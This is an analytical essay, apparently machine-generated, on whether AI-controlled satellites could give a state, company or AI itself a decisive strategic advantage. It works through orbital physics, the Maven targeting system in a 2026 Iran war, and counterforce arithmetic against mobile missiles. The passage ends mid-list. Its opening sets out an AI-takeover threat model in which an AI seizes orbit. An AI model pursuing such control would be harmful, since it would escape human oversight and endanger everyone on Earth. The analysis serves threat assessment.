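# AI, control of orbit and power on Earth

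## What orbit offers and the argument to be tested

Satellites circle the Earth at heights from a few hundred to about 36,000 kilometers. Armed forces use them to photograph the ground, carry messages, determine positions and detect missile launches. Strategists have argued for decades over whether a state that controlled orbit could also control events on the ground, and one of them, Everett Dolman, drew up a plan to seize low orbit. Advanced AI has reopened the argument. Software already helps to identify targets in satellite images, and a much more capable system might steer thousands of spacecraft at once, or build new ones with hardly any human labor. The worry is that a state or company with such a system, or the AI itself, could gain control of orbit and use it to dominate events on the ground.

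Laid out in full, the worry is an argument with four steps:

1. The actor gains the use of orbit and keeps it under attack. The cases that bear on this are Maven, the American targeting system that worked from satellite data in the 2026 war with Iran; large constellations, which spread one task over so many satellites that no single one is essential; and spacecraft that maneuver, defend themselves or make decisions far from Earth without waiting for an operator.
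2. The actor denies orbit to its rivals. Nuclear bursts and debris clouds might do this, but they could close orbit to everyone. The point of armed satellites would be to close it to rivals alone.
3. The actor uses orbit to compel or defeat its rivals on Earth. Much depends on whether satellites can find mobile missiles and submarines, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack (a second-strike capability) is hard to coerce. A scenario in which an AI holds satellites and nothing else tests how far orbit alone would get it.
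4. The actor keeps the lead. Robotic factories in orbit or on the Moon might let a head start compound. It is a separate matter whether control of space would convert into lasting power on Earth at all.

An actor that could use orbit freely while keeping its rivals out would have orbital supremacy. The full argument concerns a larger advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He meant a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to dominate the world completely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the term, adds that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from every existing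 and future attack. An AI that wrecked civilization and perished with it would not meet the definition, so AI could still be very dangerous even if the four-step argument fails.

If each step has even odds given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a probability of about 6%. That estimate is probably too low for a very capable AI, because a system clever enough to shut its rivals out of orbit would presumably be good at the remaining steps too. It is more accurate for a state with ordinary abilities and a large satellite fleet.

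### Speed rather than height

Most people picture orbit as a high place. Height is the smaller part of it. At 500 km gravity is still about 86% as strong as on the ground, and a satellite stays up only because it travels sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. The speed this takes depends on the distance from the Earth's center:

v = √(GM / (R + h))

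Here GM measures the strength of the Earth's gravity (3.99 × 10¹⁴ m³/s²), R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and h is the altitude. At 500 km, a satellite travels at 7.6 km/s, about thirty times the speed of an airliner, and completes an orbit in 94.4 minutes. The satellite's mass does not appear in the formula, so a fleck of paint and a ten-ton telescope at the same altitude move at the same speed.

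*The Physics of Space Security* (Wright, Grego and Gronlund, 2005), a reference manual by three physicists, compares the energy needed to lift a satellite to its altitude with the energy needed to bring it to orbital speed. For a circular orbit the ratio is 2h/R, where h is the altitude and R is Earth's radius, or about 16% at 500 km. The manual also gives a rule of thumb that a ballistic missile can lift a payload straight up to half its maximum range with that payload. A missile with a range of 1,000 km can therefore reach a satellite at an altitude of 500 km, but its top speed is about 3 km/s, too slow for orbit, so the payload falls back to Earth. Attacking a low satellite takes a far smaller rocket than replacing it, which makes orbit harder to hold against a rival that has missiles and the guidance to aim them.

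A launcher has to supply more than 7.6 km/s, because gravity and air resistance eat into its speed on the way up. A typical total for low orbit is about 9.4 km/s of velocity change, or delta-v, and the rocket equation says what that costs in mass:

starting mass / final mass = e^(delta-v / exhaust speed)

With an exhaust speed of around 3 km/s, a reasonable figure for conventional propellant, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is e^(9.4/3), or about 23. The payload, engines and tanks must therefore fit into about 4% of the starting mass. Rockets ease this problem by dropping empty stages, but the payloads of the modern launchers that Wright and colleagues list are still mostly between 2% and 4% of the mass at liftoff.

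This is why getting to orbit is the expensive part, and why price has so much influence on who can do what there. In 2005 Wright and colleagues gave roughly $20,000 as the typical price of putting a kilogram into low orbit. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts it at $1,500 in 2021. Reaching orbit still takes the same delta-v, but the cost of the hardware fell, in good part because SpaceX began to reuse its boosters. SpaceX hopes that Starship, the very large rocket it is developing, will make launches another 10 to 100 times cheaper, although several Starship test flights failed in 2025.

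### Why satellites cannot wait over a target

A satellite's altitude determines its speed, so it cannot slow down over a place of interest and stay in the same orbit. Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit (LEO), up to about 2,000 km, and circle the Earth in roughly 90 to 130 minutes. One at a few hundred kilometers crosses an observer's sky in about ten minutes. The Earth turns underneath it during each orbit, so its next pass over the equator is some 2,600 km farther west.

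The exception is geostationary orbit (GEO), about 35,800 km above the equator. Laps take longer at higher altitudes, and at this one a lap takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so a satellite stays over one spot. GEO suits broadcasting and detecting missile launches, where a wide and constant view matters most. It is poor for detailed imaging because a camera there is about seventy times farther from the ground than at 500 km and resolves detail about seventy times more coarsely. The polar regions are also hard to serve from above the equator.

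Steering does not help much either. According to Wright and colleagues, raising a satellite from 400 to 1,000 km requires a change in velocity (delta-v) of only 0.3 km/s, but tilting the plane of a low orbit by 30 degrees requires 4 km/s. For that turn, the satellite would have to carry nearly three times its own mass in conventional propellant. Moving halfway round the same orbit requires only 0.2 km/s but takes around 20 hours. The Aerospace Corporation (2020), a research organization that works for the US government, reduced combat between satellites to five constraints of this sort: satellites move quickly, they move predictably, they maneuver slowly, space is big, and timing is everything.

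### How many satellites it takes

So steady coverage of a place comes from having many satellites. The number needed depends on their task, and two calculations show how widely it varies.

Take communications first. A ground station generally needs the satellite some way above the horizon, because hills, buildings and thick air spoil the signal lower down. With a satellite at 500 km and a minimum of 10 degrees, draw a triangle between the Earth's center, the satellite and a user at the edge of its coverage. The angle θ at the Earth's center follows from

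cos(θ + 10°) = R cos 10° / (R + h)

which gives about 14 degrees. The covered area, or footprint, then extends about 1,560 km along the ground in every direction, and its share of the Earth's surface is (1 − cos θ)/2, or 1.5%. Dividing 100 by 1.5 gives 67. With 67 such satellites in orbit, a place on Earth has one in view on average.

Even with an average of one satellite in view, a given spot would have none more than a third of the time if the 67 were scattered at random. Operators avoid this by spacing their satellites carefully and flying some extra ones. Iridium, a satellite telephone network, covers the globe with 66 satellites at 780 km. At that altitude, the same formula gives each satellite a footprint of about 2.6% of Earth's surface, so about 1.7 are in view on average.

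The absentee ratio is the number of weapons that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given place. Wright and colleagues calculated that 48 satellites would be needed to have one in position to strike any point on the ground within about 45 minutes. A single long-range missile on the ground can deliver the same attack in the same time. They concluded more generally that orbit is better suited to sending and receiving signals, which weigh nothing, than to moving mass.

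Taking pictures is a different problem, because a camera that resolves fine detail covers only a narrow strip. Suppose an operator has 500 imaging satellites in near-polar orbits at 500 km, each photographing a strip (its swath) 20 km wide directly below. Each satellite crosses the equator twice per lap, once northbound and once southbound. In one 94.4-minute lap, the fleet makes 1,000 crossings and photographs 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 km of the equator, about half its length. Covering all of it takes two laps, so the revisit time, the interval between two photographs of the same place, averages a little over 3 hours.

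The 3-hour average counts every pass, but an ordinary camera needs daylight. A satellite that crosses a region by day on one half of its orbit generally crosses the equator at night on the other half. A camera therefore loses half the passes, and the average interval doubles to about 6 hours. The interval stays at 3 hours for radar satellites, which provide their own illumination and work through cloud.

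Even the 6-hour average makes coverage look better than it is, because the looks are unevenly spaced. If the operator spreads the orbits evenly, the daylight looks come about 3 hours apart and then stop for the night. Many imaging satellites fly in orbits that pass over at the same local time each day, so that shadows match from one picture to the next. If all 500 did so, the looks would bunch together and leave a gap of most of a day. The tracks of near-polar orbits converge toward the poles, so at 60 degrees north the average intervals are about half as long. A camera that can tilt also shortens the wait for a known target off to the side, but it misses the strip below while it tilts, so tilting helps a great deal in watching an airfield but little in searching a country.

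Doubling the fleet halves the interval. Imaging every point on the equator every ten minutes, on average, would take about 9,400 of these satellites with radar.

### What satellites do for armed forces, and who owns them

The *AU-18 Space Primer* (2023), a textbook from the US Air Force's Air University, treats navigation, communications, surveillance and missile warning as separate military missions, alongside "space control", the contest over the satellites themselves.

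Surveillance includes pictures, and private companies now sell good ones. Stanford University reproduces one that shows Antonov Airport in Ukraine burning in 2022. Other satellites pick up foreign radio traffic and radar. Communications satellites connect ships, aircraft and units in places without cables, and armies increasingly buy satellite internet for the battlefield. A receiver can work out its position from navigation satellites, such as the American GPS, if at least four are in view. These satellites also broadcast time accurate to the nanosecond, which banks and power grids rely on. Missile-warning satellites scan the Earth constantly for launches, and spacecraft also watch for nuclear tests.

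These services make ships, aircraft and missiles more effective but are not weapons themselves, so an actor with few ships, aircraft or missiles would gain less from them.

On 28 November 2026 azmth's *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026), a tracking site that draws on a public catalogue, counted 16,931 active satellites, 95% of them in LEO and 556 in GEO. By owner they divided as follows:

| Owner | Active satellites | Share |
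|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,681 | 74.9% |
| China | 1,607 | 9.5% |
| United Kingdom | 699 | 4.1% |
| Russia | 391 | 2.3% |
| Japan | 134 | 0.8% |
| All others and unassigned | 1,419 | 8.4% |

Other counts differ by several percent, partly because they define "active" differently. Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, for example, passed 11,000 satellites on 19 August 2026, according to Space Daily's *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites* (2026), and azmth counted 11,186 by late November. BGR's *How Many Starlink Satellites Are In Orbit Today?* cites one tracker's count of 10,061, which leaves out about a thousand satellites that were still climbing to their working altitude or on their way down.

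On any of these counts, a single company runs about two-thirds of all working satellites. Without Starlink, the United States would have 1,495, slightly fewer than China. The American lead in launches is just as large. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, kept by astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 3,720 of the 4,526 payloads launched in 2025 as American. These totals do not separate military from civilian satellites, and they are a poor guide to importance. GPS has 40 satellites and its Chinese counterpart BeiDou has 39, and losing its system would hurt either country far more than losing 40 internet relays.

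One country already has most of the use of orbit, and it got there without very advanced AI. It has not shut anyone else out, and Wright and colleagues argued in 2005 that no country could do so with weapons in space. They expected no lasting military advantage from being first, because a rival able to launch satellites can also shoot a hole in a screen of orbiting weapons, and space has no hilltops or straits to fortify. They also warned against confusing limits of physics with limits of cost and technology. The lack of high ground and the absentee ratio are limits of physics. The price of filling orbit with weapons is a limit of cost, and launch prices have since fallen more than tenfold. Technology limits how well a fleet could defend itself, and this is the limit that a very capable AI could change most.

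## Maven and satellite-fed targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American officers chose targets with help from the Maven Smart System, software that merges satellite pictures with other intelligence and connects the result to weapons. Iran had only a handful of satellites and no nuclear weapons. If finding targets from orbit and striking them can force a country to give in, Iran should have been one of the easier cases.

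Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment in sorting drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google, the original contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir later took over the main role. The Washington think tank CSIS gives the best public account of the present system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It distinguishes the wider program from the Smart System, the map-based software that officers use. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give that software a permanent place in its budget.

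### One target, from request to damage report

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at an Army base in North Carolina in which an AI program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target. Soldiers checked the picture and agreed that it showed a tank, which was a decommissioned one. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

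Getting a satellite picture takes more steps in a war. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a missile launcher has moved into a certain valley. The analyst requests a picture, and the satellite's operators schedule it. They then wait for a satellite to pass over the valley, which can take hours even with a fleet of hundreds. The satellite takes the picture and transmits it once a ground station or a relay satellite is in view.

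Before an analyst reviews a satellite image, a computer-vision model trained on images that people have labeled marks each likely vehicle with a yellow box on the analyst's screen. People alone could not do this at the necessary scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

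Maven then places the detection on a map with everything else known about the valley, such as intercepted radio traffic, drone video and the positions of friendly units. In 2024 the system at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before such software his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it.

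A person reviews the software's label. If an officer wants to attack, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, a job that used to involve eight or nine separate systems. Cameras show the result. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

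Maven searches and combines data and makes recommendations, while people confirm the target, choose the weapon and order the attack. Since late 2024 it has included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which officers can question in plain English and which looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon is now replacing Claude.

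According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. However, the soldiers in the exercises did not face an enemy who was trying to hide.

### What the sensors can detect

Whether the launcher shows up at all depends on the sensor. An ordinary camera collects reflected sunlight, and the finest detail it can resolve is roughly

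1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter

From 500 km, a one-meter mirror working in green light can separate objects about 30 cm apart. That is enough to tell a truck from a tank, but not through clouds or smoke, or in darkness.

Radar satellites avoid these limits by sending out microwaves and recording the echoes. Their waves are tens of thousands of times longer than light waves, so a single antenna of practical size would produce an image too blurred to use. Synthetic aperture radar solves this by combining echoes from a long stretch of the orbit as if one huge antenna had received them. It needs about 9 km of path, or a little over a second of flight, to resolve details one meter across from 600 km away with 3 cm waves. The pictures are grainy and take skill to read, and a metal decoy can produce much the same echo as a real launcher.

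Radio-frequency satellites locate transmitters passively, by comparing the slightly different times at which several satellites receive the same transmission. A millionth of a second corresponds to 300 meters of signal path, so the satellites need very accurate clocks. They can search a wide area for ships and air-defense radars in any weather, but they cannot locate a crew that keeps its transmitters off.

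Operators get the most from combining radio detection, radar and cameras. A radio signal narrows the search to a few square kilometers, radar finds a large metal vehicle there under the clouds, and a camera identifies it on the next clear pass. None of these can detect a launcher that is inside a tunnel and not transmitting.

### Analyzing pictures on board

Some of the delay comes after the satellite has taken its pictures. A satellite transmitting at 100 megabits a second would need over 13 minutes to send 10 gigabytes of images, longer than a low satellite usually stays in view of a ground station. A five-kilobyte text message would take less than a thousandth of a second at that rate, and even a slow relay link can carry it.

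A 2026 test used AI to interpret images aboard YAM-9, a satellite operated by Loft Orbital. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory supplied the software, which uses Gemma 3, a small Google DeepMind model that interprets images and text. The Bulgarian commentary site Pogled.info, citing statements by the company and the laboratory, reports that the system answered questions in ordinary language, such as where natural land gave way to human activity, and recognized rail hubs and industrial sites on its own. The site gives no error rate, and a rail hub is far easier to recognize than a launcher parked among fuel trucks.

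Pogled.info also points out that if the satellite sends only text, analysts have no picture to check when the model reports an object that does not exist. The satellite could send a small cutout of the image with the text, which would add little delay. Heat, radiation and limited power restrict the size of the onboard model. Onboard analysis might save minutes or hours between the picture and the alert, but the satellite still has to pass over the target and someone still has to approve the strike.

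### Following things that move

A launcher that drives off at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 25 km after half an hour, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometers. To track it, the military needs a sensor that follows movement. The US Air Force used to do this with radar aircraft called JSTARS, but it retired the last of them in 2023.

Doing the same from orbit is harder because the radar moves so fast. Radar detects motion by a shift in the frequency of the echo, equal to 2 × speed / wavelength. A truck approaching at 15 m/s shifts the echo of a 3 cm radar by 1,000 hertz. But the satellite passes over the ground at about 7,600 m/s, which spreads the echo of motionless ground over roughly 2 × satellite speed / antenna length, or 3,000 hertz for a five-meter antenna. The truck's echo is lost in that spread. To separate the two, engineers use two or more antennas, one behind the other, that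 view the ground from the same point a moment apart. Subtracting one view from the other removes whatever has stayed still. Aircraft produce a much larger shift, but they are small and return a weak echo over hundreds of kilometers.

The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, are developing satellites to track vehicles this way. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed canceling the E-7, a new radar aircraft, partly in favor of tracking aircraft from orbit, but Congress objected. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was to receive $2 billion for aircraft-tracking satellites, and that the system might grow to 600 satellites. The government has not disclosed how much of this was working when the Iran war began.

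In 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites that could gather intelligence with cameras, radar or radio receivers. Some of China's Yaogan military satellites fly in groups of three, which suits locating ships by their transmissions. China also keeps a camera and a radar at about the height of GEO to watch the western Pacific. From that height, they can probably detect large ships but barely detect trucks.

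### What the strike figures count

Discussion of Maven in Iran centers on two numbers, 1,000 targets struck on the first day and a capacity of 5,000 a day. The first comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said on March 2 that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War's briefing transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. He counted Israeli strikes separately.

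The evidence for the figure of 5,000 targets a day is much weaker. GZERO Media (2026) attributes it to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven and said the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterward. According to CSIS, her book cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for a fivefold gain in speed from language models, which is probably the same claim. No official has confirmed it publicly. The figure also describes how many targets the software can process, and forces actually hit far fewer.

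CENTCOM's running totals show by how much. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) relays the ten-day figure. The later figures come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *The First 29 Days* (2026) and an April 6 edition. The daily rates are calculated from rounded totals.

| Period | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
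|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| 10 days | 5,000+ | about 440 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | about 330 |
| 29 days | 11,000+ | about 310 |
| 38 days | 13,000+ | about 220 |

The campaign took ten days to strike as many targets as Maven could supposedly process in one day, and the strike rate kept falling. By then, the speed of the software was probably not limiting the campaign.

It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to the first day of strikes. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the earlier figure. Caine said the opening followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. A force with enough aircraft and missiles can strike a long prepared list quickly without AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" in March without saying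 which tool did what, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, Newsmax reports. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays an interview in which Palantir's technology chief, speaking about his own company's product, called this the first large operation "really driven" by AI.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. The news story it links to cannot support that claim because it dates from March 20, when the total was still below 11,000.

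### What came from orbit

The Pentagon has published no breakdown of targets by source. Before the war, analysts had built up files on fixed sites such as headquarters, airfields and missile bases, no doubt partly from years of satellite pictures. Caine said that strikes in the first days hit hundreds of pre-planned targets. Satellites had collected most of the images needed for these targets before the war began, so a fast link from orbit to weapon was not essential.

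Such a link would matter most for targets that appeared or moved during the fighting, but satellites were not the only source of information on these. Maven also took in drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications. In March Cooper said that pilots were hunting for threats and destroying them in real time (Minot Daily News, 2026), so aircraft crews found some targets themselves. The opening strike depended on what Caine called a trigger event, which Israeli forces carried out with help from American intelligence.

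Besides helping to find targets, satellites carried messages, guided weapons and detected Iranian missile launches. Caine said Space Command and Cyber Command acted first, disrupting Iran's sensors and communications before the bombs fell. If all American satellites had failed that morning, losing navigation and communications might have hurt American forces more than losing fresh images.

### Why so many launchers survived

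In April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Iran's leaders that the United States knew which military assets they were moving and where. This is a strong claim of persistent surveillance, and leaked damage assessments are hard to reconcile with it.

US officials told CBS News that as much as half of Iran's ballistic missile stockpile was intact when a ceasefire began in April, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Intelligence Suggests Iran Still Has Significant Military Power*. By May, Iran had about 70% of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missile stockpile, and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to a New York Times report relayed in Ynetnews' *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers*. The White House rejected that assessment and said that Iran's military had been "crushed". In November Ben Ari (2026),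 writing in Hebrew for Ynet, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US estimated Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half the prewar number. All these figures come from leaks, and they may count buried missiles differently.

Concealment hampered satellite targeting more than clouds, which were probably a minor problem because Iran is mostly dry and radar penetrates them. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports that Iran had scattered its launchers before the war and kept moving them between sites. Decoys drew some of the strikes, and crews returned damaged launchers to service within hours, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. Satellites can show that a bomb hit a tunnel entrance but not what still works inside, and American analysts seem to have overestimated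 the damage.

The other limit was ammunition. The United States had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers, and planners held some back for possible wars with China or North Korea, according to i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. The Americans knew where these bunkers were but could not destroy them, so they often settled for sealing the entrances, many of which Iran dug out.

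In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, citing Axios). Yet Iran still had its missiles. Maven could sort what the sensors detected and match it to the weapons in stock, but it could not find hidden launchers that the sensors had missed or add to the supply of bunker-busting bombs.

A better AI might have done more with the same images, for instance by using nearby tracks and traffic to tell launchers from decoys. Surveillance can also reduce missile fire without destroying launchers, because crews that expect an attack within minutes of emerging stay underground and fire less. Iran's rate of missile fire did fall during the campaign. Neither better AI nor surveillance helps much against missiles deep in a mountain. Nuclear-armed states hide their mobile launchers in some of the same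 ways, but an attacker would have to find nearly all of theirs at once.

### Fast approval and the school in Minab

People approved the targets, so the pace of the war depended on how long they took over each one. If twenty officers each spent twelve hours a day checking targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than 3 minutes at 5,000. The number of reviewers is not public, but any staff that stays the same size while the list grows fivefold has to check each target less carefully.

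On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170. The building had once been part of a military base. According to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment described by Klare, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school, and the building was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

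These explanations are compatible. Someone failed to update a file, and a fast process then carried the old label through to a strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. A current satellite image does little to prevent them if nobody compares it with the file. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the military's early AI experiments in Somalia and found no evidence that they had reduced harm to civilians.

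### What the campaign achieved

On March 2 Hegseth listed the American aims as destroying Iran's missiles, its missile production and its navy, and preventing it from ever having nuclear weapons. He denied that the war was for regime change. The campaign came closest to meeting its aims at sea, where a Pentagon spokesman said it had destroyed 92% of Iran's largest naval vessels. But officials cited by The Yeshiva World said that about 60% of the Revolutionary Guards' separate navy survived, including many of the small, fast boats that threaten shipping.

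The strikes also killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior figures. Khamenei's son now leads the country. Before the war, Iran had arranged replacements for its commanders and spread decision-making across the provinces, and in April Western intelligence services judged the regime stable and unified. Maven can help target a leader's compound, but it can't help get his successors to accept terms. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that American leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

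By June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee as Iran asserted control over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). The war had no settlement in early December, when CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran was insisting on seven conditions before it would reopen the strait, while American officials said the shipping lanes were open. At least 19 vessels had come under attack in or near the strait between November 1 and 27, and oil cost over 30% more than before the war. President Trump said he no longer needed a deal because a naval blockade was enough to keep Iran in check. The blockade had turned back 163 ships, though Iran was still exporting some oil.

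## Finding mobile missiles and submarines from orbit

Most of Iran's mobile launchers, which fired conventional missiles, seem to have survived the American strikes. If even a few had carried nuclear missiles that could reach American cities, the United States would probably not have started the war.

A rival's second-strike capability limits what control of orbit can achieve. Before an actor could dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival, it would have to destroy the rival's weapons in a disarming strike, which requires knowing where they are.

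Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that such strikes were becoming more feasible. Their summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, published by the Belfer Center, lists three ways to protect nuclear weapons: put them in reinforced silos, move and hide them, or have many of them. Lieber and Press think that accurate warheads have made silos largely ineffective and that better sensors are now making weapons harder to hide. States hide their weapons mainly on trucks and in submarines, which pose very different problems for satellites.

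### How the search area grows

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile truck driving at 60 km/h. By the next look, the truck can be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time that has passed:

area = π × (speed × time)²

After ten minutes the radius is 10 km and the area is 314 km². The area grows with the square of the time between looks, so doubling that time quadruples the area.

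The circle somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a loaded launcher weighs over 50 tons and must stay on decent roads. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007), by an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives China's average as 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometer. The last column below uses that figure.

| Time since last look | Farthest distance | Area | Road to search |
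|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 km | 3 km² | 0.5 km |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 53 km |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,800 km² | 480 km |
| 1 hour | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 1,900 km |
| 3 hours | 180 km | 102,000 km² | 17,300 km |
| 6 hours | 360 km | 407,000 km² | 69,200 km |

The fleet of 500 radar satellites described earlier would pass over a point on the equator about every 3 hours, leaving an area the size of Iceland to search. A fleet of 9,400, about nineteen times as many, would pass every ten minutes and leave an area more than 300 times smaller. Very large constellations could therefore make the search much easier than modest improvements to a small fleet would.

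The weapon also needs time to arrive. Li assumed a 14-minute flight for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 km away. A truck at 60 km/h covers 14 km in that time, so even if a satellite watches the truck constantly until the attacker launches, the truck could be anywhere in an area of 616 km² when the warhead comes down. The attacker would have to redirect the warhead in flight or use several warheads.

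### Why nearly every launcher counts

If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, five survive on average. The attacker has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of destroying all 100. To have a 50% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.3% chance against each launcher, and to have a 90% chance, it would need 99.9%.

Even a 95% chance of destroying each launcher is hard to achieve. A sensor has to detect the launcher, a person or machine has to recognize it, the track has to hold until the weapon arrives, and the weapon has to work. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the combined chance is only 81%, and about 19 of every 100 launchers survive.

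This arithmetic treats each launcher's fate as independent of the others, which is not quite realistic. An unknown tunnel might save twenty launchers together, while a stolen set of movement orders might expose all of them. Such links leave the average number of survivors unchanged but make both total success and a very bad failure more likely, and the attacker may not know which has happened until the retaliation arrives. Missile defenses might stop some of the surviving missiles, so five missiles would not necessarily destroy five cities, but few leaders would want to rely on those defenses.

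### What happens to a missile once it has been located

Silos are easy for satellites to find because they don't move. According to the Belfer Center summary, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) gives 80% instead of 90%, citing the same research before it was published. If two warheads are aimed at each of 200 silos, two silos survive on average at 90% and eight at 80%.

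Firing two warheads at one silo used to be difficult because the explosion of one that missed could destroy the next. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) explains Lieber and Press's reasoning that modern warheads may malfunction but rarely miss, so a second warhead can make up for one that fails.

China seems to have responded by building many more silos. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, estimated that if the United States had located all of China's roughly 20 silo-based missiles, it had a 55% to 95% chance of destroying every one in a first strike. Private analysts had already found several of the silos in commercial satellite images. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, describes three new silo fields that satellite images revealed in 2021, each with room for scores of missiles. Satellites found these fields easily, but an attacker now has to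 destroy far more silos or work out which ones are empty.

Li estimated how many warheads an attacker would need for a mobile launcher that it had located. He assumed that China had no effective early warning and that its launchers kept driving during a crisis. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 km, so it covers 5.75 km of road. He divided the length of road that a launcher could reach in 14 minutes by 5.75, which gives

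warheads per launcher = 0.0049 × speed²

with the speed in km/h. If the road network is so dense that the attacker must cover the whole circle, the number roughly doubles. Li considered 20 launchers and speeds of 20, 40 and 90 km/h. The table extends his formula to 60 km/h and to 100 launchers.

| Speed | Warheads per launcher | For 20 launchers | For 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2–4 | 40–80 | 200–400 |
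| 40 km/h | 8–16 | 160–320 | 800–1,600 |
| 60 km/h | 18–36 | 360–720 | 1,800–3,600 |
| 90 km/h | 40–80 | 800–1,600 | 4,000–8,000 |

Li counted about 3,070 warheads on American submarines and land-based missiles, so he concluded that 20 launchers could not survive once the United States had found them. His conclusion depends heavily on the number of launchers. Glaser and Fetter cite an American forecast that implied China would have about 100 mobile launchers by 2030. If all 100 were moving fast, the United States could need more warheads than Li counted.

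Glaser and Fetter reached lower estimates than Li because they assumed that the attacker knew which way a launcher was heading. They estimated that destroying 25 missiles would take 100 to 300 warheads if the launchers were moving and as few as 25 if they were parked. By their calculation or Li's, a small force survives only if the attacker cannot find it.

### Keeping track of a launcher

Li also tested whether satellites could follow a launcher continuously. He modeled a planned American system of 21 radar satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km, which he expected to fly between 2015 and 2020. Each satellite could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. A satellite could detect a target with a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) of 10 m² from up to 2,800 km away, if the target was moving toward or away from the radar at more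 than 0.67 m/s.

He found three weaknesses, and a launcher crew could exploit all of them at once:

- Roadside objects block the view. Beside a three-story building, a launcher is visible only when the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar cannot detect moving vehicles almost directly below it either, so Li put the chance of detection at less than one in four. Under dense trees it was almost zero.
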